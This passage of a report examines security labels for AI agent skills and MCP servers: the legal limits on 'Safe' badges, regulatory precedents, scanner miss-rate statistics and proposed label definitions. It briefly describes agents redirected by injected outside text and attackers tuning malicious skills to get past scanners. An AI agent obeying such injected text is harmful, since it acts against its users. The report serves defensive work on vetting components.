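Many agent components will never need the mark. The Act applies to products supplied as part of a commercial activity, including some that are free, but generally not to free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise. A hobbyist who shares a free skill would be outside the Act, while a company that sells an enterprise version of an open-source MCP server would probably have to comply for that version. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter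 duties and are not allowed to apply the mark.

The Act also defines software as computer code. A skill with scripts contains code, but it is unclear whether a skill made up only of written instructions counts as software. People could draw the wrong conclusion from a missing CE mark, as they can from a missing warning on a news headline. If a free skill has no CE mark, the most likely reason will be that the law doesn't require one.

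### Does a disclaimer on another page help?

Suppose a marketplace shows a green "Safe" beside a skill, while a separate page explains that the scanner found no malicious code and that no scan is a guarantee. In *.com Disclosures*, its guidance for online advertising, the FTC (2013) explains that a disclosure can limit a claim but "cannot cure a false claim". The FTC advises companies to put information that is integral to a claim immediately next to it, and not to leave necessary disclosures to their terms of use. It considers links labelled "details" or "more information" likely to be inadequate, as are symbols on their own.

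The marketplace's disclaimer would therefore probably not make the badge lawful. Someone who sees "Safe" and installs the skill may never open the page with the disclaimer, and those who do will find that the word meant something narrower. ClawHub is in a better position because its label, "Pass", claims less, so its statement that audits are not a guarantee limits the label without contradicting it.

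US guidance on environmental seals suggests how a marketplace could use a short badge lawfully, although it does not govern security claims. In one example from the eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, a product that has met a standard for reduced chemical emissions carries a globe seal, with or without the name "EarthSmart". If the product has no other environmental benefits, the seal is deceptive because it implies far more than the certifier checked. Adding the words "for reduced chemical emissions during product usage" to the seal makes it acceptable.

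Another example is an "Environment Approved" seal, which a certifier awards after examining 35 attributes. The seal is still likely to be deceptive because its wording is so general. The company can solve this by stating clearly beside the seal that it covers only specific benefits and linking to a page with the details. For a component badge, the important limit on what it covers would similarly have to appear beside it, while the scanner's version, settings and test results could go on another page.

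### Are free marketplaces covered?

These rules can apply even when a marketplace charges nothing. The FTC's 1983 statement covers effects on conduct other than buying, so a label can be material if it leads someone to install a free skill or give an agent more access. A company that runs a free marketplace usually has a commercial reason for running it, such as attracting customers to its paid services. The European rules also cover practices connected with promoting or supplying a product, even if the product itself is free.

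The law is less clear when volunteers or a charity run the marketplace. The FTC's power over companies generally does not extend to genuine non-profits, and a person who shares skills as a hobby may not count as a trader in the EU. Other laws may still apply, but a user of such a site might have less protection from a false label than a customer of a large company.

### Who answers when one firm scans and another displays?

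A certifier and a seller that displays its seal can both be liable, each for its own part. Under the American guidance on environmental seals, a seller who displays an outside certifier's seal still needs evidence for the claims the seal conveys to consumers. In September 2015, FTC staff sent warning letters to five providers of environmental seals and to 32 businesses that displayed them, according to *“Green” Certifications and Seals Do Not Have FTC Approval* (2015).

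The TRUSTe case shows that an issuer can be responsible for words on someone else's site. TRUSTe had required customers to describe it as a non-profit in their privacy policies. It told them when it became a for-profit company in July 2008, but some policies kept the old wording until 2013, and TRUSTe kept recertifying sites that used it. The FTC charged TRUSTe with supplying the means of deception. A scanner company that kept renewing a badge with outdated wording could face the same charge.

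If a scanner company reports "no known malware found" and a marketplace displays this as "Safe", the marketplace has made a larger claim and would need evidence for it. If the scanner company supplies the word "Safe" without adequate evidence, it is an obvious target for legal action, and the marketplace may be one too because it chose to show the word.

In the United States, the marketplace might have a defence under Section 230, a law that generally protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that others provide. The marketplace could invoke it for a verdict copied word for word from an outside firm. The defence would be much weaker for a label that the marketplace wrote itself or produced by combining several scanners' results, as ClawHub does with ClawScan.

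How these rules apply when an agent reads the label is also unsettled. The American test concerns the label's impression on a reasonable consumer, but a user who asks an agent to find and install a skill may never see the label. The user could argue that a false label misled them through the agent, which chose on their behalf. The issuer could reply that a well-designed agent would have read the disclaimer, since an agent can open a linked page in a moment. That reply would be weak if the marketplace sent agents the label without the disclaimer.

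## What would each word have to promise?

A word on a label has a definite meaning only if someone has set the test a product must pass to carry it. US regulators have done this for disinfectants and sunscreen, and Singapore has done it for connected devices such as cameras and routers. Marketplaces for agent components choose their own words. ClawHub's definition of "Pass", for example, sets no maximum error rate. In the example marketplace, 1% of skills are malicious. If the scanner missed no more than about 3% of those, someone who installed 30 passed skills would have at most a 1% chance of getting a malicious one. All the scanners that Yang and colleagues compared missed a larger share than that.

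### Words with a test behind them

US regulations define several words for products that kill microbes. Under the eCFR's *Antimicrobial Pesticide Data Requirements* (2013), a sanitizer greatly reduces the number of bacteria on a surface but does not eliminate them all. A disinfectant destroys or permanently inactivates bacteria, fungi and viruses, though not necessarily bacterial spores. A manufacturer that uses either word about germs that infect people must submit test results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

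EPA's *Interim Guidance for the Evaluation of Products for Claims Against Viruses* (2024) lists the pass marks for sanitizers. One for ordinary hard surfaces must kill at least 99.9% of the test bacteria within five minutes. For surfaces that touch food, a sanitizer that isn't based on chlorine or a similar chemical must kill 99.999% within 30 seconds. If a surface held a million bacteria, the first product could leave 1,000 alive and the second 10.

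The test for a disinfectant is harder. In EPA's *AOAC Use Dilution Method for Testing Disinfectants* (2023), a laboratory dries bacteria onto 60 small steel cylinders, puts each in the disinfectant for a set time, and moves it to a broth to see whether anything grows. For two of the test species, the cylinders must carry an average of one to ten million bacteria each. A product passes if bacteria grow from no more than 3 of the 60 cylinders for one of these species and 6 for the other, according to EPA's *Series 810 Guidelines FAQ* (2019). So even the word "disinfectant" allows some failures, up to a publicly available limit.

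Under these rules, a manufacturer should test the weakest formula it is allowed to sell against the hardest-to-kill virus on the product's label. A marketplace could likewise test its scanner with the weakest language model it uses. On one set of real malicious skills, Tencent's A.I.G scanner had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 but only 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

The EPA also lets a laboratory repeat a test that contamination has spoiled, but not one that the product has genuinely failed. Scanners that use a language model sometimes give different verdicts on the same files, so a marketplace needs a similar rule to stop publishers from resubmitting a skill until it passes. The third detail is that a manufacturer can alter a disinfectant's dye or fragrance slightly without new tests. One added sentence can make a skill malicious, however, so any change to its files should end the label.

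General claims need broader evidence. The EPA considers "Kills germs" too broad for a sanitizer that also works on viruses, and reserves the phrase for products with data on viruses, bacteria and fungi. Any claim about viruses must come with a list of the viruses the manufacturer tested. Virus claims that the EPA approves for sanitizers under this guidance expire on 10 October 2034 unless the agency makes the policy permanent.

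In its Federal Register rule (2011), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the words "waterproof", "sweatproof" and "sunblock" from sunscreen labels as false or misleading. FDA's *Sunscreen* explains that no sunscreen is waterproof because all sunscreens eventually wash off. A product that passes a water test can instead carry the words "Water Resistant (40 minutes)" or "(80 minutes)", and its label must include an instruction for swimmers to reapply it after that time. This wording is more useful than "waterproof" because it includes how long the protection lasts.

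The same rule forbids manufacturers from suggesting that sunscreen alone reduces the risk of skin cancer. The FDA reasoned that people could cancel the benefit by spending more time in the sun or wearing less protective clothing. A user could similarly cancel the benefit of a scan by installing more skills. Manufacturers of the stronger sunscreens may claim that their products reduce the risk only "if used as directed with other sun protection measures".

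Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) grades connected devices on four levels, shown on the label as one to four asterisks. The requirements below come from CSA's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* and the fees from its *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025).

| Level | What the device must meet | Application fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic requirements, such as no shared default password and a supply of security updates | S$57 |
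| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European standard for connected devices | S$142 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus secure development practices and a laboratory's automated check for known critical flaws and malware | S$633 |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a laboratory's attempt to break in | S$2,347 |

According to CSA's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme*, a label is valid for as long as the manufacturer supplies security updates, up to three years. This is better than a fixed expiry date alone, because the label ends early if the manufacturer stops maintaining the device. The CSA can remove a label from a device that doesn't meet the requirements, and it warns buyers that a labelled device can still be hacked. According to iTeh's *Cybersecurity*, ISO/IEC 27404, an international standard for such schemes, also covers what should happen to labels when the requirements change. ClawHub has the same problem with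 existing labels, because it has changed its checks several times in a year.

The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines its three assurance levels partly by the attacker's skills and resources. "Basic" covers known, simple risks. "Substantial" adds attacks by people with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. Laboratories such as AV-Comparatives that give awards to antivirus software consider false alarms as well as missed malware, so a product can't win an award by flagging everything.

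A good definition still needs someone to enforce it. By 2019, for example, the EPA had suspended its program for testing disinfectants already on sale while it designed a replacement.

### From a tolerated risk to a miss rate

To set a pass mark for a scanner, its issuer first has to decide how much risk users should bear. Suppose a user installs 30 skills and accepts a 1% chance that at least one is malicious. If the skills are independent, each can have a residual risk of at most

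r = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/30) = 0.000335

This is 0.0335%, or about 1 in 3,000. Bayes' rule, which gave the residual risk from the scanner's error rates, can also be solved for the highest acceptable miss rate:

m = r / (1 − r) × (1 − b) × (1 − f) / b

Here b is the base rate and f is the false alarm rate. With a base rate of 1% and skill-vetter's false alarm rate of 6.3%, the limit m is 0.000335 × 0.99 × 0.937 / 0.01, or about 3.1%. Skill-vetter's measured miss rate of 7.0% is more than twice that. Cisco's scanner missed 4.9% in its best result, but its limit would be lower, at 2.7%, because it flagged more benign skills.

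The limit depends heavily on the base rate. The last column of this table shows roughly how many malicious skills a scanner would have to catch in a test, with no misses, to demonstrate the miss rate with 95% confidence.

| Base rate | Highest acceptable miss rate | Malicious test skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31% | 10 |
| 0.27% | 12% | 26 |
| 1% | 3.1% | 97 |
| 1.9% | 1.6% | 185 |
| 12% | 0.23% | 1,300 |

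A marketplace where only 0.1% of skills are malicious could meet the target with a mediocre scanner. During an attack like the one on ClawHub in early 2026, the same marketplace would need a scanner better than any in the published comparisons. An issuer that relies on a low base rate therefore has to keep measuring it and suspend the label if it jumps.

A 1% risk tolerance won't suit everyone. A company whose agents can reach its payroll might accept only a 0.1% chance that at least one of 30 skills is malicious. If 1% of skills are malicious before scanning, the scanner could then miss no more than 0.31% of them. No single risk tolerance suits both this company and someone experimenting on a spare laptop, so a marketplace should publish the one it used.

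### How many malicious skills must a scanner catch?

A scanner that catches every malicious skill in a test may still miss others. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all n skills in the test is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a scanner catches all n malicious skills in a test, the label's issuer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Catching 97 out of 97 skills therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is at most about 3.1%. (The rule slightly overstates the number of skills needed, which is 95 by the exact calculation.) Showing that the miss rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 skills, all of them caught.

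A test that allows no misses would also often fail good scanners. A scanner with a true miss rate of 1%, well within the limit, would catch all 97 skills only 38% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses, as the EPA's test of 60 cylinders does. With 1,000 malicious skills, a scanner could miss 21 and still demonstrate a miss rate below 3.1%, and one with a true miss rate of 1% would almost always pass.

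Before the test begins, the issuer has to decide how many skills to test and how many misses to allow, and it has to publish the result whatever it is. Suppose a company tested a scanner with a true miss rate of 3.1% on 14 different sets of 97 skills. The scanner would have about an even chance of a perfect score on at least one set, and the company could advertise only that result.

The malicious skills in the test must also represent the ones that users will encounter. For this reason, the FDA set aside a favourable study of sunscreen in organ transplant patients, whose weakened immune systems made them a poor guide to the general population. Only 243 of the 886 malicious skills in the comparison by Yang and colleagues came from real marketplaces, and researchers had constructed the rest. If a scanner had caught all 243, its miss rate would be at most 1.2% by the rule of three, but only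 if the skills were independent. Real malicious skills often share an author or a template, so 243 of them may amount to far fewer independent tests. Collecting 3,000 independent ones may not be possible at present.

The same rule can put an upper limit on the base rate of malicious skills. If reviewers examined 3,000 skills picked at random from a marketplace and found none malicious, the marketplace could be 95% confident that its base rate was no higher than 0.1%. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise a malicious skill, but reviewers in one study couldn't settle a third of the flagged cases.

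### Attackers who have seen the test

The rule of three assumes that future malicious skills will resemble those in the test. An attacker can break that assumption by trying a malicious skill on a public scanner and changing it until it passes. The EPA's method doesn't have this problem, because bacteria can't deliberately adapt to the test.

Suppose a share a of malicious skills comes from attackers who have done this. All of their skills pass, so the overall miss rate is

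a + (1 − a) × m

where m is the miss rate for everyone else's malicious skills. To keep the total at 3.1%, a must be below 3.1% even if the scanner catches every other malicious skill. Just one prepared attack among every 32 malicious skills would therefore use up the whole allowance. Testing the scanner on more old skills would not change this, because their number doesn't appear in the formula.

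An issuer can get some evidence by hiring outsiders to write new malicious skills and try to get them past the scanner. It could report, for example, that two testers with a week each got 4 of 20 skills through. A more skilled attacker might do better, but this result is still more informative than a score on a fixed set if the issuer states how much time and access the testers had. The EU's assurance levels are useful here because they require the issuer to state what kind of attacker it has in mind.

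Keeping the test skills secret and replacing them regularly would stop scanner companies from tuning their products to the test. Attackers could still tune their skills to pass, because they need only the scanner for that. The better protection against attackers is to limit what a skill can do after it passes.

### Six words and their conditions

The table below is this report's own proposal. No marketplace or standards body has adopted it, and the time limits are matters of judgement. "Who answers" means who must correct a wrong label, warn people who have already installed the component, and defend the claim if a regulator or customer challenges it.

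| Word | Version covered | What it promises | Evidence to publish | When it expires | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | The exact files, identified by their hash | A named scanner examined all of them | Scanner, language model, settings, date and result | When any file changes | The marketplace |
| No known malware found | The exact files and the software they install | The scanner found no match with malware known on that date | Miss and false alarm rates on a named test | After 24 hours without a new scan, or when any file changes | The scanner company for the result, the marketplace for showing it |
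| Verified publisher | Any version the publisher has signed | The named person or organisation controls the account and signed the files | What the checker confirmed, such as a web domain or legal identity | After a year, or when the account, domain or key changes hands | Whoever checked the identity |
| Reviewed | The exact files | A qualified person read all of them and resolved every serious finding | Reviewer's name and expertise, time spent and report | After a year, or when any file changes | The reviewer, and the marketplace that chose them |
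| Certified | The version the assessor tested | It met a named standard written for this kind of component | The standard, its pass mark and the full test report | After a year, or when any file changes | The certifier |
| Safe | The exact files and the software they install, in a named agent with enforced permissions | The chance of serious harm in a stated use is below a stated figure | Base rate, error rates, outside attack tests and tests of the permissions | After 90 days, or when the component, agent or permissions change | The issuer, up to a stated sum |

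"Scanned" promises the least, and a marketplace should never show it without the result, because many people would assume that a scanned skill had passed. Even a clean result can be wrong. Cisco warns in its own documentation, which Bhardwaj quotes, that "no findings does not mean no risk".

"No known malware found" expires fastest because the list of known malware grows every day. A 24-hour limit is realistic, since ClawHub announced daily rescans in February. "Verified publisher" can cover new versions without a new identity check because the label doesn't cover what the files do. LiteLLM's signed malicious release would have met this definition, so the label needs to stay separate from the scan result.

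Under this proposal, a publisher's SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate would not make its components "certified". A marketplace could mention these documents on the publisher's profile, where readers are less likely to mistake them for tests of the components.

Gen's result for the skill macfair shows how the definitions would work in practice. Gen gave the skill a "Pass" and "Risk Level: SAFE", and listed two risk categories underneath. A version that follows the table might read:

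> **Scanned by Gen, October 2026. Result: no reason to block.**
> This skill runs commands on your computer. It also reads outside text without separating it from instructions, so someone else's text could redirect your agent.
> Miss rate on malicious skills: [figure and name of test, or "not published"].
> Covers version [hash] only.

The new badge is longer, but someone who reads only its first line will not conclude that the skill is safe. The badge can't use the phrase "No known malware found" until Gen publishes error rates on a named test. The marketplace should also offer the badge's fields in machine-readable form, so that the program running an agent can reject a label that has expired or belongs to a different version.

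### Should a marketplace use the word "safe"?

One option is to ban the word "safe" from labels. A ban would be easy to check, and the FDA's ban on "waterproof" in sunscreen labels is a precedent. No scan can show that a skill will do no harm in every agent that might use it, just as no test can show that a sunscreen never washes off. But the ban would also have to cover ticks and green shields, because cigarette makers who were barred from using the word "light" kept conveying the same message through pack colours.

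A second option is to allow "safe" only for a stated use with restricted permissions. Sunscreen labels similarly limit their claim about cancer to people who also take other precautions. For a component, software would have to enforce the limits, because users can't be expected to supervise every step. If the agent's program lets a file-tidying skill open only one folder and blocks all network access while it runs, the skill can't send those files to anyone, even if its author is malicious and the scanner missed the threat. The skill could still delete or damage the files.

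Bhardwaj has worked out part of this approach in a model where a skill declares whether it needs no access, read access, write access or full control for each kind of resource. He proves that a skill can't gain more access than it declared, provided that the environment in which it runs enforces the limits. Without enforcement, the declaration would be only the publisher's promise. He offers a design for the enforcement, but when he wrote, OpenClaw skills ran with all of the agent's system privileges, and MCP servers described the inputs and outputs of their tools without stating what access the tools needed.

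The third option is to drop "safe" and list plain facts, such as "can read your email" or "sends data to example.com". These are easier to verify, and each user can weigh them against their own situation. But even accurate facts can mislead. A sunscreen's sun protection factor (SPF) comes from a standard test, yet the FDA has to explain that SPF 15 doesn't let people stay in the sun 15 times longer. A list of facts also leaves the decision to the user, who may not know whether sending data to example.com is a problem.

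The fourth is to let an issuer write "safe" if it pays when the label is wrong. The highest acceptable residual risk in the example is 0.0335%. At that risk, a warranty covering a $100,000 loss would cost the issuer an average of about $33.50 per installed skill. Few marketplaces could afford that for free skills. Limiting the payout to $1,000 per user would reduce the average cost to about 34 cents.

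The main difficulty with a warranty is that one malicious skill can harm many people at once, which average losses don't show. The six skills in the campaign that Zenity Labs described showed 46,600 installs on the day they turned malicious. If each install had led to a $1,000 claim, the issuer would have owed $46.6 million. Victims would also struggle to prove which of their skills had stolen a password. A warranty could still be a useful signal for a few paid components, because an issuer that knew its checks were poor would be reluctant to offer one.

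The second option, enforcing permissions, is the strongest because it is the only one that limits the damage from a malicious skill that has passed the scanner. Until a marketplace can do this, it should follow the first option, leaving out the word "safe" and listing the plain facts. Once it enforces permissions, a warranty could support the word "safe" but not replace the restrictions, since a payment doesn't recover stolen data.

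### Will anyone read the details?

Many people won't read the test report behind a badge. In one eye-tracking study, more than a third of the shoppers noticed none of the seals on the websites they rated. The first line of a label therefore has to be accurate by itself.

The details can protect people who never read them, though. A researcher can check whether a published miss rate holds up on new skills, and a regulator can compare it with an advertisement. An employer can set its agents to refuse any component without a current label. All of this requires the issuer to publish more than a tick. Singapore does something similar: the box shows asterisks, and a public page, CSA's *CLS(IoT) for Consumers*, lists the requirements.

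### Do strict rules favour large companies?

Publishers can end up mostly choosing the lowest level of a label if each has to pay for its own evidence. In Singapore's cybersecurity labelling scheme for smart devices, the application fee for Level 4 is 41 times the fee for Level 1, before the laboratory's charges. Slides from the ITU (2023), the UN's telecommunications agency, appear to show that 82% of applications were for Level 1. Cost is unlikely to be the only reason for that share, because routers made up about half of the devices and qualify for Level 1 by meeting Singapore's separate router rules.

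The CSA has tried to reduce the cost to manufacturers. It waived application fees for the first year, and in 2025 it cut the Level 4 fee from S$3,810. A manufacturer with a label from Finland, Germany or South Korea pays only S$51 to have it recognised. Atlantic Council (2022) suggested extending the waiver or subsidising tests at the higher levels. But since April 2025, even applicants for Levels 1 and 2 have needed an approved laboratory to review their application, which probably adds more to the cost of a Level 1 label than the fee does.

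For most of the words in the table, the scanner company or the marketplace would pay. The cost of testing on 97 or 1,000 malicious skills is per scanner, and the result applies to every skill the scanner checks. A hobbyist's skill could therefore carry "No known malware found" on the same terms as one from a large company. Published tests could also help small scanner makers, since skill-vetter, a community project, had the best overall result in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Collecting malicious skills is harder for a small team, so marketplaces could share the cost of a common test that an independent body keeps secret.

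"Reviewed", "certified" and "safe" would still favour publishers with money, because someone has to be paid to examine each version. A marketplace can limit this effect by not ranking components with these labels above others in search results. It could also review, at its own expense, the most widely installed skills, where a mistake would harm the most people.

### Will lower miss rates bring more false alarms?

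With a given scanner, catching more malicious skills often means flagging more harmless ones. SkillSpector, for example, missed far fewer malicious skills with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3.6 but raised more false alarms. In the example marketplace, switching to GPT-5.4 would catch about 25 more malicious skills but flag about 1,500 more harmless ones, or roughly 60 for each extra malicious skill. The higher false alarm rate would also lower the acceptable miss rate from 3.1% to 2.6%, because fewer harmless skills would pass.

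Improving a check can reduce both kinds of error at once. When Yang and colleagues improved skill-vetter's checklist, both fell on skills held out from the same dataset. A marketplace can also give flagged skills a second, more careful check, as long as it measures the two checks together. Otherwise it won't notice if the second check dismisses real attacks.

A marketplace can also avoid much of the harm from false alarms by withholding the "safe" label from a skill without calling it malicious. A skill that falls short of "safe" could still carry the label "No known malware found", just as a product that fails the disinfectant test may still qualify as a sanitizer. The issuer could then be very strict about "safe" and keep its warnings for skills it has good reason to suspect. Publishers would still lose out if users avoided every skill without the "safe" label, so the issuer should report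 how many benign skills fail to get it.

### Testing a label on its readers

Before launch, a marketplace can test whether people understand a label, much as it tests a scanner. It would recruit people who resemble its users, show them a realistic listing, and ask them to explain in their own words what they think someone checked. Open questions should come first, because a list of answers would give people ideas they might not have had. The marketplace could then ask whether the label covers next month's version, whether it means that the publisher is honest, and whether they would let the skill read their email.

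The marketplace should decide in advance how much misunderstanding it will accept. The US legal test is whether a claim would mislead a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, with no fixed percentage for every case. Suppose the marketplace sets its limit at 10% and tests a label on 300 people. If no more than 21 of them read a promise into the label that the issuer hasn't made, the marketplace can be 95% confident that the true share among users like them is below 10%. If more than 21 do, it should change the wording and test it on new people.

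Understanding a label and acting on it are different, so the test should also measure behaviour. The marketplace could randomly show people the new label, the old one or none, and let them choose components for a task. In the mock-up, some components should be harmful and some should have expired labels. The results would show whether the label helps people avoid the harmful components or just makes them install more components. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who install a component would require about 390 people in each group.

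Agents need a separate test. The marketplace would show them the same listing with a valid label, a false label and no label, and reverse the order of the listings in half of the trials. A useful label would make an agent more likely to choose a component only when the label is valid. The marketplace would have to repeat the test when popular agents change models, because models differ widely in how they respond to endorsements.
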